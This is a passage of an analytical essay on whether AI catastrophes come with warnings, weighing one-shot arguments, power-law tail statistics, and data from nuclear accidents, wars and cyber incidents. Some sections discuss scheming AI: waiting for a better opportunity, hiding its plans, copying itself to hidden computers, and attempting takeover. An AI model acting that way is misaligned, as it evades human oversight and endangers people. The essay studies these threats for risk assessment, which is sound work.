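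The critic accepted this about takeovers but not about deception in general. People deceive one another for money long before they are able to seize a country, and AI systems would presumably do the same. The critic gave rough odds for four levels of warning, assuming that capabilities don't jump and that the problem is still unsolved when AI systems capable of such damage are doing a significant amount of work.

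| Level of warning | Example | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mainly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

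So even the person arguing for early warnings thought a failed takeover unlikely. The participants disagreed about the two middle rows. Hubinger expected by default that no deployed AI would cause obvious harm through deception before it was too late. He didn't count deception that researchers find in a laboratory as a warning, but his critic did, arguing that it could persuade experts. The third participant thought minor warnings would make institutions only moderately more careful, and that a failed takeover would make them far more careful.

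The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that medium-sized failures are possible. But they can't rule out an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity, because such an AI would not have caused any of them.

An AI that waits has to want something beyond its current task, hide this, judge its chances accurately and rely on other copies to hold back too. Weak systems will get some of this wrong, and in a large and varied population a few will be overconfident. The waiting argument is therefore most convincing for a small number of very capable, similar systems. For the AI population as a whole, it suggests that medium-sized failures will be rarer than people would otherwise expect. The shortfall would be largest for failures just short of a successful takeover, which are the ones people could learn the most from.

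### Ruin as an argument for precaution

The case for caution doesn't depend on AI being strategic. Taleb and his colleagues drew a policy rule from the fact that a constant risk of ruin makes ruin certain eventually. Under their rule, if an action could cause irreversible global harm, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. They reserve this rule for harm that could spread everywhere and leave local risks to ordinary risk management.

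People who repeatedly risk ruin have some chance of surviving forever if and only if the risks add up to a finite number, assuming the tries are independent and none is certain to fail. Suppose the chance of ruin is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving n tries is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half. Every try is safer than the one before in both examples, so steady improvement in AI safety would not by itself show that the total risk is acceptable.

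Applied to AI, the rule favours stopping, but one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that a worldwide ban would itself be a one-shot problem. Governments would have to find secret data centres and stop hackers from joining gamers' computers into one large machine. If they failed, a worse group might build superintelligence first.

This is a problem for Taleb's version, which can't rank two options that both risk ruin. The obvious fix is to stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and choose the option with the lower total chance of it. But then someone has to estimate both chances, and the rule alone is no longer enough to make the choice.

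Yudkowsky's case depends on the chance of everyone dying being close to 100% with current methods, rather than on this kind of precaution. Someone who put that chance at 5% would have to reject his conclusion but could still accept Taleb's. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Taleb's standard allows far less risk than that.

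### What the replies change

One objection to Yudkowsky's concept is that "one-shot" adds nothing to "extinction", since extinction is always irreversible. A participant in the discussion gave an answer that seems right: a try is critical only if the attempt itself can remove the chance of another. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails and there is still time to send a second, the first mission was not a critical try, even though the asteroid's arrival is a deadline. Launching a superintelligence would qualify, because a misaligned one could prevent anyone from launching a better one.

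A stronger objection to his conclusion is that he never measures how much learning carries over from weak systems to strong ones. In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, with some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability. But he expects people to lower that chance substantially by experimenting on weaker AIs, using them for safety research and strengthening society's defences. How much they lower it depends on how much time they have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

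Yudkowsky argues that the change will be much larger than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, but the size of a change doesn't determine the chance of failure. A defender of his view suggests that a single important difference is probably fatal, while optimists must think either that such differences are rarer or that people can survive more of them. Neither side has measured this. So even if people get only one critical try, it doesn't directly follow that they will almost certainly fail.

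Another participant observed that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it won. War is one-shot for both sides, so having a single try can't by itself make failure likely. The weaker side even has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 40% of games has a 40% chance in one game but only 32% in a best-of-five match. The participant mostly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, but bases it on how hard the problem is and how poorly safe tests match the real situation. The reply therefore means that a pessimist has to prove those two points, and someone who already accepts them has no reason to revise their estimate.

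An AI might also get only one chance at a takeover. No AI has practised one, so the first to try would have no data on how people respond. Several commenters replied that the AI and humanity aren't in the same position. If an AI released an engineered pathogen that failed and nobody noticed, it could try something else. If it had already copied itself to computers people didn't know about, it might survive being caught. A failed takeover could also kill everyone. Some readers think a superintelligence would find a takeover easy even with only one attempt, just as an adult would easily win a single game of chess against a baby.

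These considerations change the odds but don't remove the danger. The less able an AI would be to try again after a failed attempt, the more reason it has to wait until it is confident of succeeding, which makes people less likely to see a failed attempt before a successful one.

The last reply denies that every alignment failure is critical. An AI that games its test scores, or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, can do harm without trying to stop people from correcting it. If half of advanced systems turned out misaligned but only one in ten of those schemed to seize power, 5% of all systems would pose the threat Yudkowsky describes. For most of the others, this reply does answer his argument, because people would still be able to shut them down and try again. (A few might do irreversible damage by accident.)

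Yudkowsky responds that imagining a harmless mistake doesn't rule out fatal ones, just as some errors in the Maginot Line would not have cost France the war. He is right, but this leaves open how many failures would be fatal. Even a small share should not reassure optimists much, since if 5% of independently trained advanced systems were schemers, a world with 100 such systems would contain about five schemers.

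## How the shape of the tail changes the warnings before a catastrophe

Barak expects the harm from AI to rise visibly before it comes close to extinction, while Yudkowsky expects the decisive failure to come before people have learned enough. If an AI is waiting for an opportunity to act, the number of warnings depends on what it decides to do. For accidents, the number depends on how quickly failures become rarer as their severity increases. If severity follows a power law, the tail exponent α determines that rate.

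We can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming that failures of severity T or more are irreversible and smaller ones are survivable, though in reality people may recover from one failure but not from another of the same size. We also assume that failures are independent and that they all come from one unchanging power law. The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI, but they are a useful starting point.

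### Warnings per catastrophe

The chance that a failure reaches some smaller size a is (a/m)^(−α), where m is the minimum size, and the chance that it reaches T is (T/m)^(−α). Dividing the first by the second cancels m and gives the average number of failures of size a or more for each one of size T or more:

(T / a)^α

If people notice every failure at least a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe, T/a is 1,000. The table shows how many failures above each of three sizes occur, on average, for every catastrophe.

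| α | At least T/1,000 | At least T/100 | At least T/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

These numbers include the catastrophe itself, so there are about three other failures within a factor of ten of it at α = 0.6, and 99 at α = 2. Under an exponential distribution with mean T/1,000, the number in the first column would have 434 digits, so a catastrophe of that size would never happen in practice.

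The order of events is also random, so the catastrophe can come after fewer warnings than average. At α = 0.6, it has an even chance of being among the first 44 failures of size T/1,000 or more, and a 15% chance of being among the first ten. The chance that it is among the first ten falls to 1% at α = 1 and to one in 100,000 at α = 2.

An optimist who believes α is about 2 can therefore expect many failures to learn from before a catastrophe, even though the tail is heavy. If α is 0.6, the expected number drops to a few dozen, most of them far smaller than the catastrophe.

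### How far the next record jumps

People often judge a hazard by the worst case so far. If that case had severity R, the next failure to break the record will be at least k times as bad with probability

(kR/m)^(−α) ÷ (R/m)^(−α) = k^(−α)

R cancels out, so a high record doesn't make a big jump less likely. The chance that the next record is at least ten times the old one is 25% at α = 0.6, 10% at α = 1 and 1% at α = 2. The median jump is a factor of 3.2, 2 and 1.4 for the same values of α. If the worst AI failure so far were a tenth as severe as the smallest irreversible one, the next record would have a 25% chance of being irreversible at α = 0.6.

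If severity is exponentially distributed instead, a new record exceeds the old one by the mean severity on average, however high the old one was. If the worst failure so far was ten times the mean, the next record will average eleven times the mean, and the chance that it is at least ten times the old record is about 1 in 10^39.

*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of power cuts, uses the fact that if a quantity follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution with rate α. Exponential records grow by addition, and adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so power-law records grow by multiplication.

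Record-breaking failures are equally frequent whether the tail is heavy or thin. Whatever the distribution, the hundredth failure has a one in 100 chance of being the worst yet, and 1,000 failures contain about 7.5 records on average, counting the first. So people can't recognise a heavy tail from how often records occur. They have to look at how much each record exceeds the previous one, and even a long history contains only a few records.

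When the total number of recorded failures doubles, the chance that the new failures include one at least ten times worse than any earlier one is about 1/(1 + 10^α). That is 20% at α = 0.6, 9% at α = 1 and 1% at α = 2. When use of a technology is growing quickly, the new failures can accumulate in much less time than the earlier ones did.

These jumps can happen without any sudden change in AI. Barak's forecast that harm will climb before a catastrophe is fairly reliable if α is 2 and AI improves smoothly. If α is 0.6, the same smooth progress would often produce a record that looks flat for a long time and then jumps.

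### When past averages understate the risk

For α of 1 or less, the mean severity is infinite. We can see this by dividing failures into bands by size, such as $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000. Failures in each band are ten times as costly as those in the band below and 10^α times as rare. At α = 2, each band therefore adds a tenth as much to the mean as the band below it, so the total stays finite. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. At α = 0.6, each band adds 2.5 times as much as the one below.

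Even if the severity of failures has an infinite mean, the average of any list of past failures is finite. Newman explains that this average is unreliable because it may be small in most samples but has to be enormous in a few. People who have seen only an ordinary sample will underestimate the risk.

Early losses can understate the average even when harm has a ceiling. Suppose losses from failures start at $1,000 and follow a power law with α = 0.6, capped at $1 billion. The true average loss is then about $627,000. But in two out of three histories of 100 failures, no failure costs more than $10 million, and the average loss in those histories is about $58,000. Insurers who set premiums from such a history would charge less than a tenth of what they needed.

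The ceiling does greatly affect the true average. With a ceiling of $10 million, the average would be only about $98,000. When the exponent is this low, an estimate of the expected harm from AI depends mostly on the assumed worst case, because small failures hardly affect the result.

### How many failures it takes to measure α

These problems are worse because α is hard to measure accurately. The standard method divides the size of each failure above the minimum m by m, takes the natural logarithm of each result, and averages the logarithms. The estimate of α is one divided by that average. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about α/√n for n failures.

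With 20 failures and an estimate of α = 1, the standard error is 0.22, so two standard errors either way give a range from 0.55 to 1.45. If T/a is 1,000, that range implies between 46 and 22,000 warnings per catastrophe.

| Failures in the tail | Plausible α, if the estimate is 1 | Warnings per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 46 to 22,000 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 250 to 4,000 |
| 400 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 500 to 2,000 |

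Averaging the possible numbers of warnings understates the risk when α is uncertain. If 46 and 22,000 warnings are equally likely, the average is about 11,000. But the chance that any one failure turns out to be the catastrophe is either one in 46 or one in 22,000, which averages to about one in 90. Nearly all of that risk comes from the pessimistic case, so people who are unsure about α should act much more as if it were low than the average number of warnings suggests.

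It is also hard to tell whether the mean is finite, which requires α > 1. If the true α were 1.2, it would take about 144 failures to exclude α = 1 at two standard errors. Only failures in the tail count towards that number, so even a thousand trivial incidents would add nothing if the power law starts above them.

The analyst also has to decide where the tail starts, and Newman notes that his standard errors don't include mistakes in this decision or in the choice of a power law. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice of starting point can matter. Wang, an independent researcher, had 21 open-weight language models (models anyone can download) answer 10,000 factual questions each, and other models rated the severity of every error from 0 to 4. For each of the 21 models, he estimated a slope b, which is lower when severe errors are relatively common.

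When Wang let an algorithm choose the start of each model's tail, larger models tended to have lower slopes, with a rank correlation of −0.56. When he started every tail at 1.5, the correlation was +0.84. Wang thinks both correlations are real, because larger models make fewer small slips but a relatively higher share of severe fabrications. Still, two people who each saw only one of these analyses could draw opposite conclusions.

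Noisy severity ratings widen the range further. Under a rule Wang derives, n failures rated with reliability r, on a scale from 0 to 1, count as only nr failures. The average of his AI judges' scores had a reliability of about 0.55. At that reliability, the 20 failures in the example above would count as about 11, and the range would widen to between 15 and 66,000 warnings.

Cyber insurance gives an example of how quickly such errors grow. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to find more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations, almost all of which caused less than $1 billion of damage. They fitted a power law to the number of victims and extended it to much larger events. Across 10,000 random resamplings of their data, the expected wait for an event 100 times larger than the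 largest in the data averaged 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

Past events also give some reason to doubt the extrapolation. The fit predicts an event ten times the size of the largest recent one about every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine such events between 1998 and 2026 if the largest recent one cost $1 billion. They explain that most of the historical losses came before 2005, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that the past five years may not be representative of the next 200.

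Henderson and colleagues estimate α at 0.74, which implies an infinite mean, whereas the French cybercrime complaints that Dacorogna and colleagues studied had a finite one. The two results may be compatible, because the French data list each complaint separately, while Henderson and colleagues group all the victims of a shared incident together. A worm that costs 10,000 firms $100,000 each would appear as 10,000 moderate losses in the French data and as a single billion-dollar loss in Henderson and colleagues' data. People who count AI failures will face the same choice whenever many copies of a model make the same mistake.

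### What is left after people fix the small failures

In an online debate about AI safety, one researcher used the example of a fire insurer to argue that fixing problems as people find them, which the optimistic argument relies on, can fail to prevent larger ones. The company has $2.5 million in monthly revenue, and its claims follow a power law with an infinite mean. After every big fire, it finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Within a few years it has nearly eliminated the $5 million fires that used to happen once a year, and within a few decades the $25 million fires that happened once a decade. By then it has prevented 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because larger fires have other causes.

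The example assumes both an extremely heavy tail and different causes for fires of different sizes. The first assumption makes a large difference. If α is above 1, the share of expected damage that comes from the worst 5% of failures is

0.05^((α − 1)/α)

Eliminating the other 95% therefore leaves 22% of the damage at α = 2, 37% at α = 1.5 and 66% at α = 1.16. The remaining share approaches 100% as α approaches 1. If fires five times as large are ten times as rare, as in the example, α is about 1.4. The mean is then finite, not infinite, and preventing the smallest 95% of fires would remove around 60% of expected damage.

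One commenter objected that an insurer's losses are limited because it can't pay out more than the total value of its policies. That answers the claim about infinite losses, but it doesn't help with irreversible failures. There, people care about how often severity exceeds T, and the insurer's repairs don't change that rate.

Another commenter raised a sharper objection to the claim that the insurer has made things worse by removing its "warning bells", asking why small fires would warn of a supervolcano if the two have unrelated causes. The two parts of the argument do conflict. If small and large fires share no causes, preventing the small ones can't prevent the large ones, but the small ones also gave the company little information about the large ones. Preventing small fires may still make people less attentive to risk. A town that has a bad fire every year keeps its fire brigade, which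 might also help with a different kind of disaster.

The researcher's main worry was the number of different things that can go wrong. Suppose a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and some failures need an unlucky combination of six. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six, so engineers who fix one combination at a time may never make a noticeable difference. Even if each failure were small, the total risk would still come from events too rare to have occurred before.

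Another participant replied that large technology companies build valuable software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. The first participant agreed, but thought this worked because the bugs rarely kill anyone.

The participant who defended bug-fixing also thought a threshold describes when AI products become useful better than a power law does. A product might reach 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. Ordinary testing could get a product past such a threshold even if the last few failures remained. This explains well why companies would keep improving reliability, but the threshold depends on what customers will accept, and they might accept a product whose remaining failures include one that could harm everyone who doesn't use it.

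The same participant argued that an AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity through a random mistake. It would have to be trying, and to succeed it would need to handle situations it had never met before. An AI that could do that would have few accidental failures in corner cases. The participant conceded it was plausible, though, that an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations while its motives do not. If so, we can't judge the largest risk by how severe accidents are.

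### When severe failures differ in kind

Wang tested directly whether minor errors predict severe ones. For each of the 21 models, he fitted the slope to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The predictions missed both targets he had set in advance. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.44, below his target of at least 0.75. Only four predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

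The average slope barely differed between easy questions (0.92) and hard ones (0.96), but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. People could therefore estimate the shape of a tail correctly from weak systems in easy conditions and still badly underestimate how often severe failures would happen in harder conditions.

Under a power law, if every failure becomes ten times as harmful, perhaps because AI systems control ten times as many resources, the chance that a failure exceeds T rises by a factor of 10^α. That factor is about 4 at α = 0.6, 10 at α = 1 and 100 at α = 2, where a one in a million chance becomes one in 10,000. A higher α makes catastrophes rarer, but it also makes their probability more sensitive to increases in the scale of harm.

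Severe errors in Wang's data also differed in type from mild ones. Three human raters classified 519 errors and found that 71% of the mildest came from recalling a fact wrongly and none from inventing one. Among the most severe, 14% were recall errors and 39% were inventions. The rating scale explains part of this difference, because it defines its top level as confident fabrication. Improving recall would remove most minor errors but might barely affect the worst. The study measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does, so it only suggests that the same might be true of harm.

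In the extreme case, catastrophes have a different cause from smaller failures. Statisticians sometimes call such events "dragon kings", meaning extremes too large to belong to the distribution of smaller events. In a simple model, each trial of an AI system produces ordinary failures, all smaller than T, and separately has a chance ε of causing a catastrophe.

In this model, ordinary failures contain no information about ε, the chance of a catastrophe in each trial. After 1,000 trials without a catastrophe, ε could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, however many ordinary failures there were, because a record like that would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If ε were 0.3%, there would be a 95% chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 trials.

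Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary failures a year and a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. Engineers introduce a fix that prevents 90% of failures below T and none above it. Incidents fall from about 1,000 a year to about 100, but the chance of catastrophe is still 1%. A power law fitted to the ordinary failures would have the same α before and after the fix, because the fix prevents the same share of failures at every severity below T. Someone who extended the new curve to T would conclude that the risk of catastrophe had also fallen by 90%.

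The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 shows that an unusual cause can ruin a company. According to a participant in the insurance debate who worked at another trading firm that summer, Knight accidentally connected software for generating test orders to the real market. Knight fixed the problem after about 45 minutes, but the company was already ruined. More thorough testing of the trading software might not have caught the mistake, because Knight made it during installation. A record of the firm's daily trading losses wouldn't have revealed the danger either.

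*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a similar two-part model. A process behaves normally with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε its outcome comes from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution. Perrier simulates a delivery company that uses AI to automate forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, and sets the chance of an extreme failure to around 2%.

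In one version of the simulation, full automation reduces the chance that the total cost exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average cost in the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63 units. A manager who tracked only how often the cost exceeded 30 units would see a large improvement and miss the increase in the worst cases. In a second version, with different assumptions about how failures spread between stages, full automation makes both measures worse.

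Because Perrier chose the parameters, the result shows only that fewer failures and worse catastrophes can occur together. He suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies and updating them once there is enough data on AI. That would work reasonably well at ε = 2%, where 1,000 trials give about 20 extreme failures. If ε were one in a million, it would take about 20 million trials to observe 20 such failures, and if the failures were irreversible, nobody could continue the trials after the first one.

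### Warnings that do no harm

In some models, the useful warnings are not failures. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes an AI system with a fluctuating control parameter c, such as its computing power, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. (Perrier calls this parameter α, but we use c to avoid confusion with the tail exponent.) When c is below a critical value c\*, the system settles into a safe state with zero loss. When c rises above c\*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to another state with a large loss.

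Perrier's theorem relates the chance of a loss Y greater than y to the chance that c passes the threshold by some margin η(y):

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c\* + η(y))

It assumes that the margin shrinks to zero as y grows. For very large losses, the right-hand side is then the chance of crossing the threshold. This describes an all-or-nothing hazard, in which a system that crosses at all has a fixed chance of causing a loss above any level.

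In the paper's worked example, by contrast, the loss increases with the distance past the threshold, so a larger loss requires a larger margin, and η(y) grows. In the simplest case, where loss is proportional to that distance, Y has the same type of tail as c. Large losses become exponentially rare if large values of c do, and they follow a power law only if c does. A system can therefore jump into a dangerous state without having a heavy-tailed severity distribution, and Perrier gives no data showing which case applies to AI.

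The model is more useful for showing that measuring c can reveal a growing danger that incident counts miss. Suppose c takes a new value every day, following a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. The system will cross it about once in 86 years. If the average then drifts up by one standard deviation, the expected wait drops to about two years. In both cases there are no harmful incidents before the first crossing, so an incident database would show no change, but measurements of c would show the drift. The physicist who measures how close each bomb test came to igniting the atmosphere can likewise see the danger growing before a catastrophe.

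People would have to know which quantity to measure, and the model does not specify it. Neither of Perrier's models uses data on actual harm from AI, and the insurance example is a thought experiment. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses the severity of recorded AI incidents, but it treats severity as a ranking, in which a score of 4 is worse than a score of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Estimating a tail exponent requires measurements of the actual size of the harm, such as deaths or dollars.

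The largest failures might also be rarer than a power law predicts, because large events attract a response that can limit them. Henderson and colleagues point out that when the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies that had heard about it switched off their computers to avoid infection. In their data, a power law whose tail drops off at the top fitted slightly better than a pure one, though not by enough to tell the two apart. They used the pure version because they wanted a worst case. Whether such a response would limit an AI failure depends on how fast the failure spreads and whether people can still switch systems off.

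Even a catastrophe with its own cause can give warnings if it has to happen in stages. Suppose a dangerous process must get past three independent safeguards, each of which stops it 90% of the time. Each catastrophe would then correspond to about 1,000 attempts, of which 100 get past the first safeguard and 10 the second. People could estimate the risk from those attempts without suffering any harm, and could ignore thousands of unrelated failures.

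But if the safeguards share a weakness, as a company's audits of its models might, anything that gets past the first may get past all three. With the same 1,000 attempts and one catastrophe, the first safeguard might stop 999 attempts and none of the three would stop the other one. The people in charge would see many early successes and no close calls. If they assumed the safeguards were independent, they would multiply 0.1% by 10% and by 10% again, and conclude the chance of catastrophe per attempt was one in 100,000, when it was one in 1,000.

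## How severity is distributed in wars, nuclear accidents and cyber losses

Nuclear engineers have long estimated risk with probabilistic safety analysis. They list the sequences of faults that could damage a reactor's core, calculate the probability of each from the failure rates of safeguards, and add up the probabilities. For the safest plants, the estimate is about one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

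*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) compares this figure with the operating record. The figure implies an 86% chance of no core damage over the 15,000 reactor-years that commercial plants had run by then. But three accidents did cause core damage, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors.

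The comparison is slightly unfair because most of those reactor-years came from older plants, for which the international guideline is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents would be 19%, compared with about 0.05% at the lower rate.

### Rarer accidents and a heavier tail

Another approach is to study recorded losses instead of engineering models. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. They counted any unintended event at a nuclear facility, including mines and fuel plants, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They converted all losses, including evacuation, clean-up and lost production, into 2013 dollars and added $6 million for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, their main analysis uses only the roughly 100 accidents that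 cost at least $20 million.

Accidents of that size have become much rarer per reactor since the 1970s. The rate dropped after Chernobyl and then levelled off at about one a year worldwide. The distribution of costs changed earlier, around the time of Three Mile Island.

| | Before 1980 | From 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents costing at least $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost of these | $283 million | $77 million |
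| Shape of the tail | Roughly exponential | Power law, α of 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Number among the 15 costliest | 11 | 4 |
| Costliest accident | $8.2 billion (Rocky Flats, 1957) | $166 billion (Fukushima, 2011) |

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry introduced full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that such reforms suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones, and may even have made extreme ones more common. They think safety improvements to complex systems often have this effect.

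With α this low, a few accidents account for most of the total cost. In the journal version of the paper (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), Chernobyl and Fukushima cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a short summary by the same researchers, attributes about 94% of all costs to the ten worst accidents.

Learning from small failures does not necessarily prevent large ones. The nuclear industry learned from its many small accidents, and accidents became less frequent, but the two costliest came afterwards. Accident frequency alone is therefore an incomplete measure of safety.

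The list of the 15 costliest accidents makes the finding more modest, though. Only four happened after 1980, when the world had many more reactors, so accidents costing more than about $1.3 billion became rarer too. But three of those four cost more than any earlier accident.

The largest nuclear accidents may also have a different cause from the rest. When Wheatley and colleagues measured accidents by the radiation released, most followed a power law, but Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union formed a cluster far above it. They call these outliers dragon kings, and think an accident may become uncontrollable once enough safeguards have failed. The evidence is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but comes from only 15 releases, and it is weaker when accidents are measured by cost (p around 0.1). Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive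 empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, later found the same combination of a power law and a runaway regime in a much larger set of accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage.

### Doubts about the nuclear data

The evidence that the tail is heavy is much stronger than the evidence that it became heavier. The test that Wheatley and colleagues used to compare the two periods is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution, where costs clearly fell. The evidence at the extreme consists largely of the three accidents that cost over $10 billion. If these three were placed at random among the 103 accidents in the table, all of them would fall after 1980 about 18% of the time.

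Operators may have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if reactors were no safer. Wheatley and colleagues think the median fell because of both better safety and better reporting.

Some criticism comes from two of the same researchers. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, describe a new collection of about 900 events and call it "of much higher quality" than the earlier one. They consider it misleading to count accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors as core-damage accidents in commercial power. Of the 15 costliest accidents, 11 happened before 1980, and eight of those 11 were at such places, including five at Sellafield in Britain, which began as a weapons site. Comparing the two periods therefore partly means comparing different kinds of facility.

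The cost estimates are an even bigger problem. The 2015 study put the cost of Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion, while the 2018 database puts it at $110 billion to $225 billion, mostly because it includes safety improvements that other plants had to make afterwards. For the same reason, the database lists a cost of $32 billion to $54 billion for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. With these figures, there were extremely costly accidents before 1980 as well, and much of the apparent change in the tail disappears.

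The improvements may not belong in the total, since they made reactors safer. Without them, the estimate for Three Mile Island is $10 billion to $25 billion, still several times the earlier one. The third-costliest accident in the 2015 data, at Tsuruga in Japan, is missing from the 2018 list of events costing over $5 billion.

A few accidents still account for most of the cost after these revisions. In the new database, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make up almost 80% of the total cost of 870 civilian events.

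Evidence also suggests that the industry reduced the risk of large accidents. Engineers can estimate the probability that each precursor would have ended in core damage, then add these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years to estimate the expected rate of core damage. Using this method, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found that the US rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. All three disasters involved core damage, so the improvement extended beyond minor accidents.

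However, the estimate may miss rare events that plants were not built to withstand. About 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010 followed sequences absent from the regulator's safety models. Without earthquakes and a tsunami in Japan, the estimated rate for Japan, South Korea and India would be similar to that for the US and western Europe. The nuclear record therefore suggests that learning worked well for faults inside the plant but much less well for rare shocks from outside. Ayoub and Sornette attribute 95% of the remaining risk to external factors.

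An activity with heavy-tailed losses can still be safe enough to continue. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and costs $100 billion on average, the expected cost is $10 million per reactor-year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculate that this adds about 0.1 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, far less than the harm from fossil fuels. The calculation holds only if losses have an upper limit that society can afford. In the 2015 model, the expected annual loss for all reactors is $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, but about $20 billion if one could cost 100 times as much.

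### Why two curves can fit the same accidents

Even perfect cost figures would leave the shape of the tail uncertain. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line. A lognormal bends downwards, but one with high variance bends so gradually that a short stretch looks straight.

In an appendix, Wheatley and colleagues fit several curves to accidents from the whole period. A single power law fits poorly, while a lognormal fits about as well as two power laws joined at $800 million. The slope of their lognormal corresponds to an α of about 0.3 at $20 million, 0.6 at $800 million and 1.2 at the cost of Fukushima. With only 23 accidents above $800 million, it is hard to tell whether the slope changes abruptly there.

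Extending both curves shows why this matters. The table gives the chance that an accident costing at least $20 million reaches each size.

| Cost | Lognormal | Two power laws |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 1 in 610 | 1 in 450 |
| 10 times Fukushima | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100 times Fukushima | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for an accident as large as the largest so far, but differ by a factor of about 20 for one 100 times as costly. At one accident a year, testing even the middle row would take thousands of years. Either curve would do for everyday planning, but the estimated chance of a failure far larger than any on record depends mostly on which curve is chosen. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* notes that researchers often choose according to the custom of their discipline.

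### Wars and terrorist attacks

The record of wars is much longer but less reliable. In a chapter written with Pasquale Cirillo, Taleb studies conflicts over roughly the past 2,000 years, concentrating on those that killed more than 50,000 people. They adjust for missing conflicts and errors in historical death tolls, and model deaths as behaving like a power law up to a ceiling, the world's population.

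They find no sign that the risk of violent conflict has been falling. They also find that the gaps between large conflicts are memoryless, so the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come. Long quiet periods are common in such a process. If wars of a given size occur once a century on average, a 75-year period has a 47% chance of containing none.

Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated a tail exponent of about 0.5 for battle deaths and found that the relative peace since 1945 could be a chance fluctuation. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Nuclear deterrence or trade may well have made large wars less likely, but the record is too short to confirm it.

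The results also depend on what counts as one war. Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years into several, which divides its death toll among them.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-largest attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) fitted power laws and other heavy-tailed curves to a worldwide database of attacks and estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large since 1968. The attacks were therefore unusual, but they could have come from the same distribution as smaller ones, so they were not necessarily a dragon king.

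The 2014 reply *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* questions whether history alone can support forecasts of rare human acts. A forecast made in 1864 from past data would have predicted that no US president would be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were. The reply also cites research showing that terrorist attacks come in clusters, so assuming they are independent can lead to wrong estimates of the risk after an attack.

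### Data breaches

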